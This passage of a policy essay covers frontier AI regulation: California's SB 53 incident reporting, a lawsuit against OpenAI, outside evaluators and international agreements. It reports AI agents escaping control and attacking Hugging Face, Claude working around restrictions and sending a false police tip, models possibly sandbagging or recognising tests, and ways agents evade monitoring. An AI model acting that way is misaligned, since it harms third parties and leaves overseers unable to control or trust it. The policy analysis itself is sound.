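A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". A regulator that relies on safety cases therefore needs reviewers with the time and expertise to look for flaws in the argument.

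### How a judgment can fail

Testers may miss an ability because they don't try hard enough to draw it out. An attacker may have months to experiment, while participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Safeguards can also hide an ability during testing. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, because models otherwise tend to refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions, but any error of this kind makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

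A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic found no sign of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which makes the lack of findings less reassuring. In its August report, Anthropic said its argument about harmful aims was limited by the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

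A test also stops helping regulators judge whether a model has crossed a threshold once every new model passes it. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company had begun to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on judgment because many of the tests had become too easy for its models. Small differences in scores can also mislead. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version of the virology test, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 respectively on an updated version. Anthropic reasonably treats such gaps as unimportant. If a legal duty began at 0.57, however, the choice of test version would determine which of the two models it covered.

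The last problem is that developers judge their own models. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests in-house and made the decisions, and it earns money when it releases a model. Its August report lists a change to its threshold for novel weapons. There can be good reasons for such a change, but a measurement is harder to trust when the company being measured can change the threshold. Outside experts took part in the biology exercises, but METR's (2026) evaluation of Opus 5.5 covered AI research, not biology, and was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

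Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release that earlier model under ASL-3 but that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down". An unreliable process can still produce several correct decisions in a row, especially if no model so far has been close to the threshold. Anthropic publishes enough detail for outsiders to make these criticisms, and a regulator should not conclude that developers who publish less have fewer problems.

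### The costs of false alarms and misses

If a developer wrongly decides that a model is dangerous, the mistake harms legitimate users. Anthropic set cautious safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and acknowledged that they sometimes blocked harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This suggests that most of the original blocks had stopped requests that Anthropic later considered acceptable. Some of the people affected may have been working on vaccines or treatments, which also protect against biological attacks.

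Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and ten of them want to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else stops about 50,000 legitimate users. If the developer loosens the filter, it might catch only eight attackers but wrongly block only 7,500 people. One more attacker then gets through, and 42,500 fewer people lose access. If each attacker who gets through adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the additional attacker has an expected cost of $10 million. Loosening the filter is then worthwhile if a wrongful block costs more than about $235 on average. These figures are invented, but a developer that sets a filter makes this kind of trade-off even if it never calculates it.

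Special access for trusted users can reduce the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has weaker biology restrictions than the public version. However, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". The case is evidence that trained professionals may misuse a model, but it doesn't show how much the model would have helped them or would help a beginner.

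Failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold can do far more harm than a false alarm, especially if the developer has released the model's weights and can no longer correct the mistake. A developer that plans to release weights therefore needs stronger evidence of safety than one that keeps them private, even if their models have the same abilities.

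## Writing duties that produce evidence, and revising the rules

A regulator that can't yet tell whether a model is dangerous can impose an evidence-seeking duty instead of banning the model or doing nothing. The main purpose of such a duty, which might require testing or incident reporting, is to produce information about risk. Weak evidence can justify the duty because the duty usually costs far less than a ban and its results help the regulator decide whether to go further. But the information has to reach someone who can act on it, which has been a problem in California, the first US state to impose such duties on frontier developers.

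### Fifteen duties and who has them

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would apply whatever the risk turns out to be. In February 2025, they checked which of these measures Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the US had adopted.

| Group | Measures | Where they were fully in place |
|---|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks and tests systems | Canada, EU, South Korea, Britain, US |
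| Basic facts | Registering models; describing their purpose and size; recording computing resources | Registration in China, the EU and South Korea; descriptions in the EU; computing records nowhere |
| Risk management | Internal risk assessments; outside assessments; plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures | Internal assessments in Brazil, the EU and South Korea; shutdown procedures in Brazil; plans and security in the EU; outside assessments nowhere |
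| Events after release | Monitoring reports; incident reports | Both in the EU; incident reports in Brazil |
| Scrutiny | Access to the documents; comparison of documents in court; whistleblower protection | Whistleblower protection in China and the EU; the others nowhere |
| Tracing | Labels on AI-generated content | China |

The EU had nine of the 15 in full and five in part. Britain and the US each had only a government institute.

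No country let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues think such comparisons would push developers to match the industry's best practice, because a company with unusually poor records would be in a weak position if sued. Comparisons might also encourage every company to file the same cautious text, so a court would need to look at what a company did as well as what it wrote.

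Some of the comparison needs correcting. It lists Brazil's AI bill as enacted, but only the Senate had passed it. Canada's proposed AI law, which accounted for four of the country's partial marks, had lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. The biggest change since then has been in the American states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. By a rough count, California's SB 53 covers eight of the 15 measures at least in part.

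### How California's law works

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the state. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights, who makes decisions and how they would respond to an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, along with the results of their risk assessments, as Brookings explains. The law doesn't set a standard for any of this. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

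Outsiders can still compare a company's published commitments with its actions. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore possibly SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. They disagreed partly over an ambiguous passage about when OpenAI had to add safeguards, so these frameworks can be hard to enforce when they are vague.

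Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
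- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, also lets members of the public report incidents, but the office has to review only the reports from developers. Large developers must separately send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally.

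Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that even state legislators may receive them with alleged trade secrets removed. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report could help an attacker. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. So few companies train frontier models that the office may struggle to include useful details without identifying the company involved.

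SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who finds a danger outside her job may have to rely on general employment law. Employees who qualify can recover legal fees if they win in court, according to the National Law Review.

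Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest that counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of that revenue.

### What the first year showed

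In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a review of California's SB 53 by a team under Scott Singer. The team found that risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns within a year, and that the law had already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. But they called SB 53 only a first step. They argued that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that it must also decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first.

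These findings are mostly about the law's design. The duties had applied for only ten months, and most of what companies had reported was confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the law had made models safer. The team also had ties to its subject. Singer helped write the report that first proposed "trust but verify", and by publication one of his co-writers worked for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic. They know the law unusually well, but the state would benefit from a second review by people who had no part in creating it.

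Commentators also disagree about whether the law provides much verification. Singer's team wrote that the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The incident-reporting provisions support Stanford's view, since they require the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but give it no power to inspect a laboratory or run a model.

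### Reporting in New York and the EU

New York's amended RAISE Act has a shorter deadline and higher penalties for repeated violations. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
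| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A short deadline gets a warning to officials sooner, but the first report will contain less. The EU code therefore calls for updates while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its end. California lets developers amend a report but doesn't require them to.

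Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do so. California's emergency office lacks these means of verification. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Until the Commission uses its new powers in a contested case, it will be hard to judge how much difference they make.

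### Why information doesn't arrive

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, just over six months after SB 53 took effect. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is understandable under the law's definition, since nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe, and it is debatable whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But a law meant to give early warning of catastrophes needs to cover near misses, because an incident that has already killed someone is no longer an early warning.

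The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the attack better, but lawyers could still dispute whether the AI Act covers an experimental model that its developer has not put on the European market.

Developers also can't report what they haven't noticed. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting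 it "unacceptable".

A 15-day deadline that ran only from the day of discovery would have done little about most of a delay like this. It may even reward a developer for not looking for incidents. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and notices 30, and a third of those meet the legal definition, so it files ten reports. If it improves its monitoring and notices 60, it files 20, although its models are no more dangerous. A regulator that treated the increase as a sign of worsening safety would be punishing the company for better monitoring. Reporting rules therefore work best with a duty to monitor.

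OpenAI asked California for such a duty in August, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers are still training and evaluating models.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

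Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

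OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

If Bonta's figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents. This wouldn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, since many of the incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's definition. The totals also don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. But an investigation uncovered the larger number and a lawsuit made it public, which is a slow and expensive way to get safety information.

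Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than the penalties.

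Even complete reports are useful only if the government has people to read them. Suppose five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, and an analyst needed three working days for each incident. That would be 1,200 days of work a year, or between five and six full-time analysts. A state the size of California could afford them, but they would need the technical skill to question a company's account, and developers compete to hire the same people.

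### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work within a company can find problems that it has missed or would prefer not to report. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

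In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An earlier project gives some idea of what this access can achieve. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that no published framework would have shown. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

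Unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority and have a legal right of access, METR depends on an invitation, and it admits that this dependence influenced parts of its report on the July attack. A law could remove some of this pressure by giving approved evaluators a right of access.

Payment can create a similar conflict. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalled that before the financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many poor mortgage securities got top ratings. He would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long tested how products fail. A regulator could also collect fees from developers and choose the evaluators itself, so no evaluator would depend on pleasing a particular client.

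California has begun to build a market for AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, and a developer's decision to have such an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability if it is later sued (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A second law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. The EU code goes further and asks signatories to use independent evaluators, unless a model is at least as safe as one already on the market or they can't find anyone qualified.

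### If-then commitments

Regulators are more likely to act on evidence if they have decided in advance how they will respond to it. If-then commitments do this by linking a test result to a required protection. For example, if a model can break into well-defended networks without help, its developer must isolate it from the internet before testing it further. In a real example from August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security.

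The trigger has to leave enough time to build safeguards. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task doubles every six months, the developer tests it every three months, and building the safeguards takes nine months. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger just after a test, and a year goes by before the safeguards are ready. Its score will have quadrupled by then, so the trigger should be at a quarter of the level considered dangerous. It could be higher if the developer had to stop work on the model until the safeguards were in place.

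A low trigger will sometimes impose unnecessary safeguards, and a trigger tied to one test can become useless when models' abilities exceed what the test can measure. A law could fix the kind of ability that matters and the protection it requires, and let a technical agency update the tests. In disputed cases, someone other than the developer should decide whether a model has reached the trigger.

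### Review and expiry dates

An if-then commitment covers only dangers that people have already thought of, so rules also need a way to change when new ones appear. California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on SB 53's definitions, because lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to let the attorney general write new rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A weakness the department identifies in January 2027 might therefore remain in the law until January 2028.

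The European Commission can act faster in some areas. It can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk at the EU level. The Commission may then evaluate the model or demand information, but it doesn't have to. Creating new duties would require new legislation, and the Commission's first full evaluation of the Act is not due until August 2029.

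Another method is an expiry date, after which a rule ends unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must then show that the rule still makes sense, which answers the worry that a mistaken rule will last forever. But legislatures also fail to renew laws for reasons unrelated to their merits. The US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress didn't extend it in time, and lawmakers revived it only in November. An expiry date therefore suits a costly restriction better than a reporting duty, since losing the reports would leave legislators with less evidence for deciding what to do next.

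California is now considering much larger changes. After an executive order in September 2026, state officials and four outside experts recommended that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes proposals for wider incident reporting and for powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. None of these proposals is law. Lorica doubts that anyone has defined recursive self-improvement clearly enough to regulate it, and asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training system would count. A legislature could start by requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated, which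 would also help legislators write a definition.

### Too little protection or too much paperwork

Many safety advocates think disclosure duties have become a substitute for protection. In September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals told US Senate leaders in a letter that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked Congress to let the government set enforceable safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers could not tell whether companies followed even their own commitments.

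The Hugging Face attack supports much of this. OpenAI had already published a safety framework, and reporting afterwards could not have stopped the agents. When the danger is clear and a good precaution is known, such as isolating a model during a hacking test, regulators should require that precaution. Evidence-seeking duties are more useful for risks that nobody yet knows how to prevent, and they can also show whether the required precautions work.

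It is harder to tell whether weak laws delay strong ones. California moved from a transparency law, SB 53, to proposals for binding standards in little more than a year, which suggests that requiring disclosure need not end the debate over stronger rules. But the incidents of 2026 probably did more to prompt those proposals than companies' filings under SB 53.

Others object that these duties burden companies without any proven benefit. OpenAI said its new security measures had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An expert who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that OpenAI's request for more regulation might help it keep its lead over rivals that can't easily absorb such costs. The objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring and isolation than against reporting. Lorica, who is generally wary of new AI rules, would support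 requiring developers to monitor their agents, report serious internal incidents and regularly reassess their security.

Nobody has shown that SB 53 has prevented an accident, and doing so would be difficult because no similar group of frontier developers works outside its reach. California could still measure whether the law's duties work as intended. It could track how many incidents officials first heard about from victims or journalists, how long developers took to notice the others, and how many reports led a company or the state to change a safeguard. If reports were read for several years but changed nothing, companies would have a good case for repealing the reporting duty.

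## Agreeing on a common minimum across borders

California's law requires frontier developers to tell a state office about critical safety incidents they discover, even if most of an affected model's users live elsewhere. The EU has its own reporting system, and many countries have none. A common minimum would close some of these gaps, but governments would have to agree on it while they still disagree about how dangerous the models are.

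### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the risk

In 1995 Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a decision for different reasons. One government may want developers to test models because it fears loss of control, another because it fears hackers, and a third because it wants its companies to have test results they can use abroad. All three can require the tests without deciding whose reason is right.

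By the earlier break-even figures, the $2 billion rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a disaster is above 1%, and the $50 million reporting duty is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.5%. Suppose three governments accept these figures but put the chance at 5%, 2% and 0.6%. All three would want the reporting duty, but the most sceptical would reject the $2 billion rule. A fourth that put the chance at 0.1% would reject both, though it might still join in return for something else, such as access to a large market.

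An agreement among many countries tends to be weak, because its most sceptical member decides how far it goes. Governments can partly avoid this by agreeing on how to measure a danger while each sets its own limit. For example, police forces in many countries measure alcohol in drivers' blood in similar ways, although the legal limit is zero in Hungary and 0.08% in most American states.

The major powers may have more common ground than their public quarrels suggest. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that they worry about the same four dangers: AI-enabled cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. The article describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank,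 to cover models that pass a threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations and have abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Developers of these models would test for the four dangers before release, and the article suggests that they report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

The evidence for this convergence is mixed. It includes laws, as in South Korea, but also a draft bill in the US Congress and the internal policies of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The article also describes loss of control as the most debated of its four risks, so agreement is weakest on the risk with the least evidence. The proposed threshold would still work as a minimum. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below it, but the EU could keep regulating that model under its own lower threshold.

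### Five tools for a shared floor

Governments have several ways to put a common minimum into practice:

| Tool | What governments must agree on | Who checks | What happens to a country that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | What to measure and how | National institutes or the developers themselves | It has no say in the tests but suffers no penalty |
| Mutual recognition | Which laboratories are competent | Each government, for laboratories on its territory | Its developers may have to repeat their tests abroad |
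| Technical standards | The text, and which laws refer to it | Private certifiers or national regulators | Its exporters may have to follow the standard anyway |
| Certification tied to market access | Minimum duties for national regulators, and trade penalties | International auditors | It loses access to markets and perhaps to chips |
| Treaty with a threshold | The threshold, the audits and who can order a pause | A network of national institutes | It can carry on training unless members withhold chips or trade |

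Common tests are the easiest place to start. Government AI institutes already compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and have run joint exercises since 2024. This work is necessary because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or amounts of time.

Mutual recognition goes a step further. In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory had followed common test guidelines and rules of good practice. A government can still ban a chemical that another member allows, but it can't reject the data just because the tests took place abroad. AI regulators could copy this arrangement without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

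Regulators may take a long time to trust one another's inspectors, though. The EU and the US agreed in 1998 to work towards recognising each other's inspections of medicine factories, but American officials approved the last of the EU's national inspectorates only in 2019. Both sides had already regulated the industry for decades. AI evaluators have had much less time to build a record, and frontier models change too quickly for regulators to spend 21 years reaching agreement.

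Technical standards record agreed practice in a document that laws and contracts can refer to. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write them through committees of experts, many of whom work for companies. A standard is voluntary until a government writes it into law or a customer insists on it. This makes standards fairly easy to adopt, but regulators may end up enforcing a text that drew most of its expertise from the companies they regulate.

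*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger proposal, in which an international AI organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether each country's regulator held developers to the agreed minimum. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips needed to train AI.

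Trager and colleagues modelled this on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but individual countries impose the penalties. If the US finds another country's supervision inadequate, that country's airlines can't add new services to the US. Governments agree on safety rules for ships through the International Maritime Organization. The country whose flag a ship flies must enforce the rules, but other countries can inspect the ship in their ports and detain it.

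The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It can't fine these countries, but banks and investors become more cautious about dealing with them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being on the "grey list" reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. A loss of that size could persuade a government to comply even if it thought the underlying risk was small.

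All three systems rely on an airport, a port or a bank where someone can stop a transaction. AI has fewer such checkpoints. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and anyone can download a model's weights without passing a border post. Cloud services and chip sales are easier to control. Certification also needs the largest markets to take part. If the US stayed out, members would have to give up most of the leading models to enforce the rules, which few governments would do.

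Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty covering AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers above this threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a model's development if the risk was unacceptable.

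A sceptical government might sign such a treaty because it expects nobody will ever need to order a pause. But members would still have to define unacceptable risk and decide who judges it, and they would probably do so under great pressure if a leading company's most valuable model was at stake. They would also have to keep updating the compute threshold.

### What governments have agreed

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the US, Canada and Japan have signed, but the convention binds only countries that ratify it. It needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

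Members must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". Each government decides what is appropriate and reports to a conference of members that has no power to fine it. The convention leaves out national defence and most research, and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Governments can also choose whether to apply its duties directly to companies or deal with them in some other way. The convention is binding, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test a frontier model for the abilities discussed here.

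The United Nations has so far concentrated on evidence and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research without recommending policies. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose duties. The panel could still help governments agree on a common minimum by giving them a shared account of the evidence to debate. But in February 2026 the US, which supervises most leading developers, voted against appointing the panel's members, and this may limit the panel's influence on the US government.

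In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, a group of leaders asked for more. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
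- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

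The request to companies is oddly worded, since a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring tests.

When the Finnish president published the Call on 21 September, it had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc reported that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, and the Call remained open to others. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the US and China, the signatories were mostly asking for control over models that companies build in other countries.

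Government.nl lists nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early reports gave different totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch government's list. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

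Governments and companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries, but did not commit to a particular liability rule.

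The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to having ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is probably the most useful one in the declaration, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the declaration.

Other promises are easier to keep without changing anything. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could argue that the evaluators it already works with are enough. The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires nothing of a developer in a country with no such standards.

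### The White House Joint Commitment

The US government had chosen its own approach at the end of September. After a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended), to use controls against hacking by models, and to accept independent audits. An independent board-level committee would review reports on the controls.

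The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered.

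Although this is an American document, it could affect other countries more than some international documents do, because its signatories sell models around the world. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Joint Commitment and the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta and xAI have made promises to the White House that they have not made to the governments in Paris. A foreign regulator could ask these companies for the audit results, but nothing Duball describes would oblige them to comply.

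### Talks between the US and China

A minimum standard that leaves out the US and China would miss most frontier models. The two countries' leaders have started to talk about AI risks, but with different aims. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

They nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

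On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear what kind of incident would call for an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

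Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent announced that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise covers how armed forces use AI and does not require developers to test their models. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

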